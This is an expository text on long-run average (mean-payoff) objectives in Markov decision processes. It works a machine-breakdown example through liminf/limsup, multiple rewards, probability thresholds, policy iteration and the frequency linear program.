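Many systems have to meet more than one objective. Chatterjee and Velner (2012), in *Hyperplane Separation Technique for Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games*, mention a system that must keep both its average response time and its average number of unnecessary grants below given limits. The simplest model of a conflict between two objectives has a single state with two loops, one with rewards (1, 0) and the other with rewards (0, 1), where each pair lists the rewards for the two objectives.

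After any number of steps the two running averages add up to 1, so the two liminf payoffs add up to at most 1. The controller can get (1/2, 1/2) by alternating between the loops, or another split such as (0.3, 0.7), but no pair with a larger sum. Under limsup it can get (1, 1) by switching loops in blocks of factorial length, which bring the first average close to 1, then the second, then the first again. If the blocks double in length instead, the swings in the averages raise both limsup payoffs from 1/2 to 2/3 and lower both liminf payoffs from 1/2 to 1/3, compared with alternating at every step.

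Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in their graph games with one reward function, a player can meet a threshold under liminf exactly when it can meet it under limsup, and that this fails with two reward functions. Their counterexample also has two loops. By alternating between the loops for longer and longer periods, a player can bring even the total reward for each function back above any fixed threshold infinitely often. But no strategy makes both liminf averages at least 0, because the pair of averages can at best equal a mixture of the two loops' values.

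Chatterjee and Velner use liminf as their standard definition and describe the limsup results as simpler. A single controller that can always return to earlier states can easily satisfy limsup requirements by pursuing each goal alone for ever longer periods, so that the goals hardly interact. For the system with response times and grants, this would mean answering quickly but wastefully for a long time, then efficiently but slowly for much longer, and so on. Few people who specify both requirements would accept that, so liminf, the more cautious reading, is better here.

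Liminf requirements can also need infinite memory. Suppose the two loops are at different states, and each move between the states takes one step with reward (0, 0). To get exactly (1/2, 1/2) on a play, the controller has to keep switching, but the switches must become rare enough that they don't lower the long-run averages. Phases of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on achieve this. A finite-memory policy can only come close. A coin toss that chooses one loop forever also gives each count an expected payoff of 1/2, but every play then has payoff (1, 0) or (0, 1). With several reward functions, then, a requirement on each count's expected payoff can be met while every play fails, even if all the running averages converge.

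Infinite memory helps much more if the objective is the larger or smaller of several averages. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Velner, 2012) gives an example in which one state has two loops with costs (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the goal is to minimize the larger of the two liminf average costs. A finite-memory policy eventually repeats a cycle. If a fraction α of the cycle's steps take the (9, 1) loop, the average costs are 8α + 1 and 9 − 8α. The larger of these is smallest at α = 1/2, where both equal 5.

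An oscillating policy follows the loop with costs (1, 9) until the first average has fallen to 2, then the other loop until the second average has fallen to 2, and keeps alternating this way forever. Because the averages always add up to 10, one is at 8 whenever the other is at 2, so each new phase must last about six times as long as everything before it. Both averages return to 2 infinitely often, so both liminfs are at most 2. If the phase lengths grew factorially, both liminfs would be 1, the lowest cost on either loop.

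The advantage arises because liminf is the lenient choice for costs. Under limsup, no policy can get below 5, since at every moment at least one of the two averages is 5 or more. Liminf also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a finite-state controller, because there may be no best finite-memory policy, only a sequence of better and better ones. For two-player games whose objectives combine averages through maximum, minimum, sum and negation, Velner shows how to compute the limit of what finite memory can achieve. Deciding whether some finite-memory strategy meets a given threshold in these games is as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals. That problem asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution, and it was open when Velner wrote.

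### Uncertain transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the designer knows the transition probabilities only roughly and plans for the worst case within some set. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) report in *Beyond discounted returns* that a positional policy is still optimal for the average reward if the set is closed and bounded and the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. They also report that if the probabilities for different actions in the same state are linked, an optimal policy may not exist, and where one exists it may have to depend on the history.

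The choice between liminf and limsup may not matter even when positional policies no longer suffice. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) studies problems where the optimal average is the same from every starting state. If the corresponding optimality equation has a solution, that solution gives the optimal value under both liminf and limsup.

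### Infinitely many states

Unbounded queues and counters lead to MDPs with infinitely many states. The running averages may then diverge even if the controller has no choices. For example, the rewards along a chain of states visited one after another can form the doubling-block sequence. With unbounded rewards, the liminf of the averages can be −∞ and the limsup +∞. Mayr and Munday (2022) show this in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* with a chain whose n-th step has reward (−1)ⁿ2ⁿ.

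Optimal policies also become more complicated. In an example that Mayr and Munday adapt from Puterman's textbook, the states form an infinite line. With 1 added to every reward, staying in the k-th state gives a reward of 1 − 1/k and moving to the next state gives 0. A positional policy either stays in some state k forever, for an average of 1 − 1/k, or keeps moving forever, for an average of 0. So no positional policy reaches 1, but a policy that stays longer and longer in each successive state does, because the moves become rare and the reward for staying rises towards 1.

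This example needs only one counter, but the general case needs two. Mayr and Munday study how to maximize the probability that the liminf of the running averages is at least 0. They prove that a controller can come arbitrarily close to the highest probability without randomizing, if it knows the current state, the number of steps so far and the total reward so far. Neither counter is enough alone, even with extra finite memory. The same holds for achieving the highest probability exactly, where that is possible. Both numbers are useful because the running average is the total reward divided by the number of steps.

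These requirements come from averaging, not from unusual rewards or an unlimited number of options. They remain even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1 and each state has at most two possible successors. Mayr and Munday show that if the objective instead concerns the liminf of the individual rewards and each state has finitely many successors, positional policies are enough even with infinitely many states.

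## Choosing the requirement: expected average, payoff 1, or payoff above a threshold

A requirement on a policy's long-run average can concern either the expected payoff or the probability of a good payoff. A requirement about probability also needs two numbers. The payoff threshold λ1 fixes how good a play has to be, and the probability threshold λ2 fixes how likely such plays have to be:

P(payoff ≥ λ1) ≥ λ2.

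For the breakdown machine as it stands, the same policy is best for both expectation and probability. The controller can undo any bad situation with a repair, and "always run" has payoff 10/11 both in expectation and on almost every play. The choice between the two criteria matters once an action has permanent consequences.

### An overhaul that may wreck the machine

Suppose the controller can also overhaul the machine whenever it is up. The overhaul takes one step and earns 0. With probability 0.95, the machine never fails again and earns 1 at every later step. Otherwise, it breaks permanently and earns 0 at every later step.

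| Policy | Payoff of a play | Expected payoff | P(payoff ≥ 0.9) | P(payoff = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| always run | 10/11 almost surely | about 0.909 | 1 | 0 |
| overhaul at once | 1 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The right policy now depends on the requirement:

- If the goal is the highest expected payoff, the controller should overhaul, for an expected payoff of 0.95.
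- If the payoff must be at least 0.9 almost surely, the controller should always run. Overhauling fails because one play in twenty ends with a wreck.
- If the payoff must be 1 almost surely, no policy will do.

No policy achieves payoff 1 with probability 1. Let p be the probability that a given policy ever overhauls. If p is 0, the payoff is at most 10/11 on almost every play. If p is positive, the payoff is 0 with probability 0.05p. Postponing the overhaul doesn't help, because the payoff doesn't depend on any finite initial part of the play.

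### Many machines or one

Brázdil and colleagues call the two views the expectation objective and the satisfaction objective, and illustrate them with a file-hosting service. A user has a 20% chance of a 2000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The expected speed is 0.2 × 2000 + 0.8 × 20 = 416 kB/s, a sensible measure for the administrator, who cares about total traffic. But no user gets 416 kB/s, and someone who needs at least 1500 kB/s cares about the 20% chance of a connection that fast.

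They conclude that expectation suits the aggregate behaviour of many instances of a system, while satisfaction suits particular executions. An owner who overhauls a thousand machines ends up with about 950 perfect machines and 50 wrecks, for a combined average of about 0.95. An owner with only one machine takes a 5% risk of permanently wrecking it to gain 0.09 per step. The argument for expectation assumes that the overhauls succeed or fail independently. If all thousand depend on the same batch of spare parts, their owner is in the same position as the owner of one machine. Chatterjee and Doyen (2016), in *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider satisfaction more relevant for critical systems.

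An expected payoff does imply something about single plays, but not much. Let v be the expected payoff and q the probability that the payoff is at least λ1. Plays that reach λ1 have a payoff of at most 1, and the others have less than λ1, so v ≤ q + (1 − q)λ1. Rearranging gives

q ≥ (v − λ1)/(1 − λ1).

An expected payoff of v = 0.95 guarantees only that the payoff reaches λ1 = 0.9 with probability at least 0.5. Conversely, if the payoff is at least λ1 with probability at least λ2, the expected payoff is at least λ1 × λ2.

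Requiring an expected payoff of 1, the maximum, is the same as requiring a payoff of 1 almost surely, because if v = 1, the bound gives q = 1 for every λ1 below 1.

The main objection to expectation is that it hides risk. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, point out that a policy with an acceptable mean may have an unacceptably high probability of a low average. They add that this insensitivity is not always a fault, and it isn't one for the owner of many independent machines.

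A subtler objection concerns limits on expected cost. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares limiting the expected cost with requiring the average cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. The two constraints are equivalent for certain classes of MDPs, but in many other problems they allow different policies and lead to different optimal policies. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy under constraints on expected frequencies can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, according to which the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state it reaches. Constraints that apply to each play don't have this problem.

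For example, suppose the expected average cost may be at most 10, and a factory randomly gets an old or a new machine at the start. The best plan might spend 15 per step on an old machine and 5 on a new one. Once the old machine has arrived, continuing with the plan breaks the limit of 10, so a planner who started afresh would choose differently. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) shows that a form of the principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way. In the example, the limit would become 15 for an old machine and 5 for a new one. This would not satisfy a regulator who wanted every factory to stay below 10.

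A probability threshold below 1 causes the same difficulty. "Payoff 1 with probability at least 0.95" allows the overhaul, but if the overhaul fails, the controller can no longer meet the requirement.

### How likely a good play has to be

Filar and colleagues look for a policy that is good enough instead of optimal. They compare choosing λ1 and λ2 to a statistician's trade-off between two kinds of error, because raising one threshold usually means lowering the other.

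In a finite MDP whose state the controller sees, the trade-off between the payoff threshold λ1 and the required probability λ2 is a step function. With the overhaul available, the controller can reach any λ1 up to 10/11 with probability 1, and any higher λ1, up to 1, with probability 0.95. A requirement of payoff 0.92 with probability 0.95 can therefore be raised to payoff 1 without lowering the probability. Raising λ2 from 0.95 to 0.96, however, would rule out the overhaul and lower the best possible λ1 to 10/11.

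Filar and colleagues prove that the trade-off always has this shape. Each maximal end component has a best average, which a controller that stays in the component can achieve almost surely and has no chance of exceeding. The highest achievable probability can therefore change only when λ1 passes one of these finitely many averages. A communicating MDP has only one such average, so the highest achievable probability is either 0 or 1 for every λ1. Without the overhaul, therefore, λ2 = 0.01 and λ2 = 1 would impose the same requirement.

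Chatterjee and Chmelík argue for λ2 = 1. In many applications, such as a randomized scheduler that must let every thread make progress, the correct behaviour has to arise with probability 1. They also note that even where a lower probability would be enough, the right value is hard to choose because the model simplifies the real system. If the model gives the overhaul a 95% chance of success, the true chance may differ by several percentage points.

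This is a good reason to avoid a λ2 that is only a guess, but choosing 1 doesn't remove the dependence on the model. If the modeller leaves out a failure that happens once in a million runs, the policy works "with probability 1" only in the model. If the modeller includes the failure and it is permanent, there may be no policy that meets the requirement, however unlikely the failure is.

A still stronger requirement covers every play, including those of probability 0. Under "always run", the machine could break at every run, which gives a payoff of 1/2, so this policy guarantees only 1/2. "Always slow" guarantees 0.8. Such a requirement ignores the transition probabilities, as if an opponent chose the random outcomes.

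In MDPs, a controller that can bring the probability of a good play arbitrarily close to 1 can also make it equal to 1. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) shows that this can fail if every play must also meet a lower threshold. The paper's result is for averages over windows of bounded length, but the same thing can happen with the ordinary limit average. Suppose each attempt at a task earns 0 and succeeds with probability 1/2. After a success, the controller earns 1 forever. It can also stop trying and earn 0.8 forever. If every play must have a payoff of at least 0.8, the controller can try up to twenty times before settling for 0.8, which gives payoff 1 with probability above 0.999999. To get payoff 1 with probability 1, it would have to keep trying for as long as it failed, and the play where every attempt fails would have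 payoff 0.

### Several rewards, and both views at once

With a single reward function, positional policies are enough for either view. With several, both views need more complicated policies, but in different ways. Brázdil and colleagues describe an MDP with two states, each with a loop, and a one-way transition from the first state to the second. The first loop has rewards (1, 0) and the second has rewards (0, 1). As with the earlier pair of loops, a coin toss that fixes one loop forever gives each reward an expected payoff of 1/2. Here the controller must also remember the result of the toss, because if it leaves the first state with a fixed positive probability at every step, it almost surely leaves eventually, and the payoffs are (0, 1).

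In general, two memory states suffice under expectation if the policy may update its memory at random. Under satisfaction, meeting a requirement exactly can take infinite memory, as with the two loops joined by moves that earn nothing, but randomized policies without memory can come as close as desired. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, for both expectation and satisfaction, one can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets a given requirement.

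A designer can also combine both views. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* studies an early version of this problem, in which the goal is to maximize the expected average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit with probability 1. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2017), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to other probabilities and to several rewards. One of their examples is an investor who maximizes the expected long-run profit while keeping at least a 95% chance of a non-negative average.

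For the machine, suppose the payoff must be at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.97, and subject to this the expected payoff should be as high as possible. If the controller overhauls with probability p and otherwise runs forever, the payoff is at least 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.05p, so p can be at most 0.6. The expected payoff is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.934.

No positional policy does as well, because overhauling meets the threshold only with probability 0.95 and never overhauling has an expected payoff of at most 0.909. So even with a single reward, the combined problem can require both randomness and memory, as Chatterjee and colleagues prove. In this example, the policy could use the machine's random breakdowns instead of a coin flip. If λ2 is 1, a positional policy is again enough.

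With several rewards and λ2 below 1, a requirement can be read in two ways. Chatterjee and colleagues call it conjunctive if each reward must reach its threshold with a given probability, and joint if all the rewards must reach their thresholds together with that probability. The joint interpretation is stronger. If each of two rewards reaches its threshold with probability 0.8, both may do so together with probability as low as 0.6. Their example of a case that needs separate probabilities is a download service that guarantees at least 5 Mbps to 95% of its premium connections and at least 8 Mbps to 80% of them.

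Clemente and Raskin (2015), in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, combine a good expected average with a minimum that must hold either almost surely or on every play. In their example, a system serves two types of task from either of two configurations, a slow one that uses little energy and a fast one that uses more. Always using the slow configuration consumes 3 units of energy per task on average, but its worst-case average time is 60 units per task. To guarantee a worst-case average of 24, the controller can serve one task from the slow configuration, then three from the fast one, and repeat, which raises the expected energy use to 14. Requiring the minimum almost surely instead of on every play makes such problems easier to solve, and Clemente and Raskin show that finite memory is then enough.

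### The two payoff constraints, and three meanings of "qualitative"

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the definitions are:

- The qualitative payoff constraint is the set of plays whose payoff is exactly 1.
- The quantitative payoff constraint with threshold λ1 < 1 is the set of plays whose payoff is at least λ1.

Each constraint is a set of plays. It becomes a requirement on a policy only when combined with a probability threshold, as in "payoff 1 almost surely".

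The qualitative constraint needs a scale on which 1 is a reward that the process can keep earning. Suppose the machine's designer adds a one-off bonus of 10 for installing it, then divides all rewards by 10 so that the largest is 1. A step of full-speed running now earns 0.1, so no play has payoff 1, even with a perfect machine. The designer should ignore rewards that can occur only finitely often when choosing the scale.

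"Qualitative" has at least three meanings in this literature:

| What makes it "qualitative" | Where |
|---|---|
| the payoff must equal 1 | Chatterjee and Chmelík |
| the probability must equal 1 | Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) |
| the goal comes from temporal logic, for example "repair every breakdown", and has no rewards | Brázdil and colleagues; Gaba |

Chatterjee and Chmelík would therefore call "payoff at least 0.9 almost surely" a quantitative constraint and "payoff 1 with probability at least 0.95" a qualitative one. Chatterjee and colleagues would do the reverse. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) also uses "qualitative" for probabilities, but includes those arbitrarily close to 1. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) uses the word for both payoffs and probabilities. It also separates an "exact" qualitative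 constraint, payoff 1, from a "limit" version, in which the payoff must be at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0 but the policy may depend on ε. The two are equivalent for a single controller that sees the state of a finite MDP. From here on, "qualitative" refers to the payoff.

### Payoff exactly 1

A play can have payoff 1 even if infinitely many of its steps earn less than 1. Suppose a play earns 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 1 at all other steps. After a thousand steps it has lost 10 units of reward and its average is 0.99. After a million it has lost 20 and its average is 0.99998. The total loss grows without limit, but the payoff is 1 because the losses become rare enough. In general, the payoff is 1 exactly when, for every ε > 0, the fraction of steps that earn less than 1 − ε tends to 0.

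This tolerance can be useful. Suppose the perfect machine must be inspected infinitely often, and each inspection earns 0. Inspecting at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets this requirement with payoff 1. A finite-memory policy that almost surely keeps inspecting forever does so at a positive long-run frequency, so its payoff is below 1.

Chatterjee and Chmelík give a simple test for finite-memory policies. The payoff is 1 almost surely exactly when every recurrent class that the resulting Markov chain can reach earns 1 at every step. The proof has two halves:

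1. If every reachable class earns 1 at every step, only the steps before the chain enters a class can earn less, and there are almost surely finitely many of them.
2. If a reachable class contains a state with reward r < 1, the long-run frequency f of that state is positive, and the average in the class is at most 1 − f(1 − r), which is below 1. The chain enters the class with positive probability, so the payoff is not almost surely 1.

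Under a finite-memory policy, payoff 1 therefore does mean that losses almost surely stop.

"Always run" fails the test because its only recurrent class contains "down", which earns 0. Overhauling fails because the chain can reach the wreck. The test depends only on which transitions have positive probability and which steps earn 1, so the exact probabilities don't matter. "Always run" would still fail if the machine broke down once in a billion runs, which would give an average of about 0.999999999.

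Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen consider this a major advantage, because a numerical error in the transition probabilities doesn't change the answer. They also point out that payoff 1 is the strictest guarantee. It requires no choice of threshold and leads to efficient algorithms that work on the graph of possible transitions.

However, giving a possible event probability zero can reverse the answer. If the "perfect" machine fails once in a million steps and then needs a one-step repair, its payoff drops only to about 0.999999, but it no longer meets the constraint. The modeller can use inaccurate probabilities as long as the model includes everything that can happen.

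A designer also can't use the constraint to compare designs that fail it, such as "always slow" with payoff 0.8 and a machine with payoff 0.999999. The constraint suits tasks where a reward of 1 marks correct behaviour and the controller can eventually stop making mistakes, such as a system that has to recover from a fault and then work properly, but not a machine that will always need repairs.

### Payoff above a threshold

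Most performance requirements allow some continuing loss. For example, Chatterjee and Doyen describe a system whose average power consumption must be at most 5 units and whose average latency must be at most 10. Thresholds can express such limits, but whether a policy meets them may depend on the exact transition probabilities.

If the machine breaks down with probability p per run, "always run" averages 1/(1 + p). With λ1 = 0.9, it meets the requirement exactly when p is at most 1/9, about 0.111. The average is 0.909 at p = 0.1, which is enough, but 0.893 at p = 0.12, which is too low. No other policy can then reach 0.9 almost surely, because going slow averages 0.8 and overhauling risks a wreck. A designer who knows only that p lies between 0.08 and 0.12 can therefore promise an average of 0.89, but not 0.9.

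The extreme value 1 escapes this problem because of how averages work. In a recurrent class with frequencies f₁, f₂, … and rewards r₁, r₂, …, the average is

f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …,

where the frequencies are positive and add up to 1. The sum can equal 1 only if every reward is 1, whatever the frequencies are. For a value in between, a high reward can compensate for a low one, and whether it does so depends on how often each occurs. The bottom of the scale behaves like the top. Under a finite-memory policy, the payoff is almost surely above 0 exactly when every reachable recurrent class contains some positive reward. An intermediate threshold is safe from errors in the frequencies only if all the rewards in a class lie on the same side of it, as with a threshold of 0.75 for a machine that always goes slow.

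Probability thresholds follow the same pattern. Whether a finite-memory policy reaches a good recurrent class with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, but whether it does so with probability 0.95 depends on the numbers. If the overhaul succeeded with probability 0.94, "payoff 1 with probability at least 0.95" would be out of reach. This gives four cases:

| | Almost surely (λ2 = 1) | With probability λ2 between 0 and 1 |
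|---|---|---|
| payoff 1 | depends only on which transitions are possible | also depends on the chance of reaching each recurrent class |
| payoff at least λ1, between 0 and 1 | also depends on the frequencies inside each class | depends on both |

A threshold can also be strict or non-strict. Chatterjee and Chmelík use "at least λ1" in their abstract, which makes payoff 1 the special case λ1 = 1. Their formal definitions use "strictly greater than λ1" instead. No payoff can exceed 1, so payoff 1 then needs a separate definition.

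For one reward function and a visible state, requiring a payoff of at least λ1 differs from requiring a payoff above λ1 only if λ1 equals the best average of some maximal end component. For example, "always run" meets "at least 10/11 almost surely", but no policy meets "above 10/11 almost surely". At λ1 = 0.9 the two requirements give the same answer. If the payoff is strictly above λ1, the running average eventually stays above λ1, which a payoff equal to λ1 does not guarantee. Under "always run", the running average almost surely keeps falling below 10/11, by smaller and smaller amounts.

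With several rewards, whether the threshold is strict can also change how much memory the controller needs. For the two loops joined by moves that earn nothing, getting at least (1/2, 1/2) on a play requires infinite memory, but a controller that needs strictly more than 0.49 for each reward can use fixed phases of, say, a thousand steps. Chatterjee and Doyen, citing Clemente and Raskin, note that in MDPs generally, finite-memory policies can do as much as infinite-memory ones when the thresholds are strict. A strict threshold leaves some slack for a finite-memory approximation. A designer who wants a finite-memory controller may therefore prefer the strict version, with almost no loss in performance.

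A last objection to every limit-average requirement, with or without a threshold, is that a play can satisfy it and still have bad spells of any length, as the play with ever longer blocks of 0s showed. The window objective rules such spells out. In Gaba's version, every position from some time on must start a window of at most ℓ steps whose average reaches the threshold. Under "always run", the machine is extremely unlikely to break on each of the next thousand runs, but over an infinite play such a stretch almost surely occurs infinitely often. A window that starts with a repair in such a stretch has an average of at most 1/2 until the stretch ends. Longer stretches also almost surely occur infinitely often, so "always run" almost surely fails the window objective for every threshold above 1/2 and every window length ℓ. "Always slow" meets it for thresholds up to 0.8, even with windows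 of a single step. For an owner who needs to avoid long bad spells, slow is the better policy, although its long-run average is lower.

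## Solving both requirements when the state is visible

If the controller sees the state and the designer knows the transition probabilities, the earlier two-step method for long-run problems works for both payoff constraints. The designer finds the end components that are good enough, then computes the chance of reaching one. Finding the good components takes no arithmetic for payoff 1, but it requires computing averages for a lower threshold.

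Both procedures below run on the breakdown machine with the overhaul, written out in full:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | run | 1 | up with probability 0.9, down with probability 0.1 |
| up | slow | 0.8 | up |
| up | overhaul | 0 | perfect with probability 0.95, wreck with probability 0.05 |
| down | repair | 0 | up |
| perfect | run | 1 | perfect |
| wreck | wait | 0 | wreck |

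### Payoff 1: deleting actions from a graph

1. Delete every action that earns less than 1.
2. Delete every state that has no actions left and every action that may lead to a deleted state. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Find the end components of what remains.
4. Restore the original process and find the states from which the controller can reach one of these components with probability 1.

In the machine example, step 1 leaves only the action "run" in the states up and perfect. Down and wreck now have no actions, so we remove them. Running in up may lead to down, so we also remove that action, and then up itself, which has no actions left. Only perfect remains, and it is an end component.

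Step 4 repeats the deletions, this time with all the original actions. It deletes every state that has no path to the target, then every action that may lead to a deleted state, and continues until there is nothing left to delete. The wreck has no path to "perfect", so step 4 deletes it and then the overhaul, which may lead to it. Without the overhaul, up and down have no path to "perfect", so a controller that starts from up can't get payoff 1 almost surely.

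Step 4 works because every state that survives it has a path of surviving actions to the target that takes at most n steps, where n is the number of states. The controller completes this path with at least some probability δ > 0. If chance diverts the play from the path, the play lands in another surviving state and the controller tries again. The probability of k failures in a row is at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which tends to 0.

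If a failed overhaul only left the machine down, the owner could repair it and try again. Step 4 would then delete only the wreck, and overhauling whenever the machine is up would give payoff 1 almost surely, even if the overhaul succeeded only once in a thousand attempts.

If a play in some end component can have payoff 1, part of that component remains after we delete every action that earns less than 1. This holds even if the play takes such actions infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough. The component's best average is then 1, and a positional policy achieves it (the frequency program below shows why). Under that policy, some recurrent class earns 1 at every step, so none of the actions it uses are deleted.

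Each pass of the search for end components splits the graph into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states that can all reach one another, and then deletes the actions that may leave their set. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* notes that Tarjan's algorithm does the splitting in linear time. Every pass except the last two breaks up at least one set, so about n passes are enough. Step 4 also needs at most about n passes. With m possible transitions, the whole procedure takes time at most proportional to n × m.

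### A threshold: comparing components

For a payoff of at least λ1, the procedure is:

1. Split the MDP into its maximal end components.
2. Compute the best average of each.
3. Keep the components whose best average is at least λ1.
4. Maximise the probability of reaching one of them, and compare it with λ2.

The machine has three maximal end components. The working machine, consisting of up and down, has a best average of 10/11, the perfect machine has 1, and the wreck has 0. The overhaul belongs to none of them, because the controller can't return after taking it. As before, the probability is 1 for λ1 = 0.9, because the controller starts in a good component, and 0.95 for λ1 = 0.95, because it has to reach the perfect machine.

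Step 4 contains a trap. Let p be the highest probability of reaching the perfect machine from up. Repair always succeeds, so the probability from down is also p, and the natural equation is

p = max {0.9p + 0.1p, p, 0.95},

with one term each for run, slow and overhaul. Every p from 0.95 to 1 solves it. The equation allows the controller to postpone the overhaul forever while still counting on its success. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.95.

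*Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) avoids this trap by collapsing each maximal end component into a single state. This state keeps the actions that leave the component and gains a "stay" action, which ends the process in a winning or losing state. With rewards between 0 and 1, staying wins with probability equal to the component's best average. The highest probability of winning then equals the best expected payoff. Staying with the working machine wins with probability 10/11 and overhauling with probability 0.95, so the controller should overhaul.

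With a small change, the construction handles a threshold. Staying in a component now wins with probability 1 if the component's best average is at least λ1, and with probability 0 otherwise. We then compare the highest probability of winning with λ2.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe earlier methods for thresholds that use one linear program for each maximal end component and another to combine the results. They use a single linear program instead, which can also maximise the expected payoff.

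### Gain and bias

The remaining task is to compute a component's best average. Begin with a fixed positional policy, and write r(s) for its reward at state s and P(s′|s) for the probability that it moves from s to s′. Its gain g and bias b satisfy

g(s) = Σ P(s′|s) g(s′),

g(s) + b(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′|s) b(s′),

where the sums run over all next states s′. According to the gain equation, one step doesn't change the expected long-run average. The bias equation splits the reward of a step into the gain and a change in the expected head start. Adding it up over n steps gives

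expected total reward = n g(s) + b(s) − E[b(sₙ)],

where sₙ is the state after n steps. The bias terms stay bounded, so dividing by n leaves g(s), the long-run average.

For "always run", up and down have the same gain g, and the bias equations are

g + b(up) = 1 + 0.9b(up) + 0.1b(down),

g + b(down) = 0 + b(up).

The equations still hold if we add the same constant to both biases, so we can set b(up) = 0. Then b(down) = −g and g = 1 − 0.1g, which gives g = 10/11 and b(down) = −10/11. Both values match those we found earlier by direct reasoning. With several recurrent classes, each has its own free constant, so we fix the bias of one state in each.

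### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration uses these equations to improve a policy:

1. Choose any positional policy and solve its gain and bias equations.
2. At each state, find the actions with the highest expected gain after the step. If the current action is not among them, switch to one that is. If any state switched, return to step 1 with the new policy.
3. Otherwise, compare only the actions that passed step 2, and choose the one with the highest immediate reward plus expected bias, keeping the current action if it ties. If any state switched, return to step 1. If none did, the policy is optimal.

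Suppose the machine's owner starts with the policy "always slow". Under this policy, the states up and down have gain 0.8, perfect has gain 1 and wreck has gain 0. Running or going slow keeps the expected gain at 0.8, but overhauling raises it to 0.95, so the owner switches to overhauling.

Now up and down have gain 0.95, and all three actions at up tie in step 2, because running or going slow once only postpones the overhaul. With the biases of perfect and wreck set to 0, up has bias −0.95 and down has bias −1.9. Step 3 then breaks the tie in favor of overhauling, which scores 0, against −0.045 for running and −0.15 for going slow. The policy doesn't change, so the algorithm stops with gain 0.95.

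Running scores −0.045 because one more step of running earns 0.05 more than the average of 0.95, but with probability 0.1 it causes a repair step that earns 0.95 less than the average, and 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.045. If the breakdown probability were 0.04, running would score 0.012, and the algorithm would switch to "always run", with an average of 1/1.04, or about 0.962. So comparing biases can reveal a policy with a higher gain even when comparing gains shows no improvement.

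Step 3 must consider only actions that passed step 2. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* points out that the procedure in Puterman's textbook omits this restriction, although the textbook's proofs include it. Suppose the overhaul is removed and the owner can scrap a working machine for a one-off reward of 1, leaving a wreck. Under "always slow", with the biases of up and wreck set to 0, scrapping scores 1, going slow 0.8 and running 0.92. An unrestricted comparison would therefore choose scrapping over earning 0.8 per step forever.

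Each switch leaves the gain at least as high as before, so the owner can stop early and keep the latest policy. There are finitely many positional policies, and the algorithm always finishes, but Fearnley showed in 2010 that it needs exponentially many rounds on some MDPs with random transitions.

Howard's algorithm can be slow even without randomness. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) construct average-reward MDPs with deterministic actions and at most four actions per state. On these MDPs, the algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of states before any state reaches its optimal gain. Its successive policies count upwards in binary.

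Howard's algorithm changes the policy at every state where it can be improved. Zhong and Ye also study a rule adapted from Dantzig's simplex method, which changes the policy only at the state with the largest improvement and then solves the equations again. For deterministic MDPs with N states and M state–action pairs, they prove this rule needs at most on the order of N³M² log²(2N) rounds.

### The linear program over frequencies

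Another approach searches over long-run frequencies instead of policies. Let x(s, a) be the fraction of steps on which the controller is in state s and takes action a. For a single maximal end component, the program is:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a;
- Σ x(s, a) = 1, summing over all states and actions;
- Σ x(s′, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′, where the left side sums over the actions at s′ and the right side over all states and actions.

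The last line is the balance condition used earlier for "always run". For the working machine, balance at down gives x(repair) = 0.1x(run). The frequencies add to 1, so x(slow) = 1 − 1.1x(run), and the objective is

x(run) + 0.8(1 − 1.1x(run)) = 0.8 + 0.12x(run).

This is largest when x(run) is as large as possible, at 10/11. The best average is then 10/11, with no steps spent going slow.

No policy can do better than the program's optimum, even with infinite memory. Over the first n steps, the number of times a play enters a state differs from the number of times it leaves by at most 1. The expected frequencies therefore satisfy the balance conditions with an error of at most 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

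The program also shows why positional policies are enough. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of independent equations. Suppose k states have positive frequency, and ignore the rest. There are k balance equations, one of which follows from the others, and one equation for the total, so at most k equations are independent and at most k variables are positive. Each of the k states needs at least one action with positive frequency, so each has exactly one. The controller takes that action in each of these states, and from the other states of the component it moves towards them.

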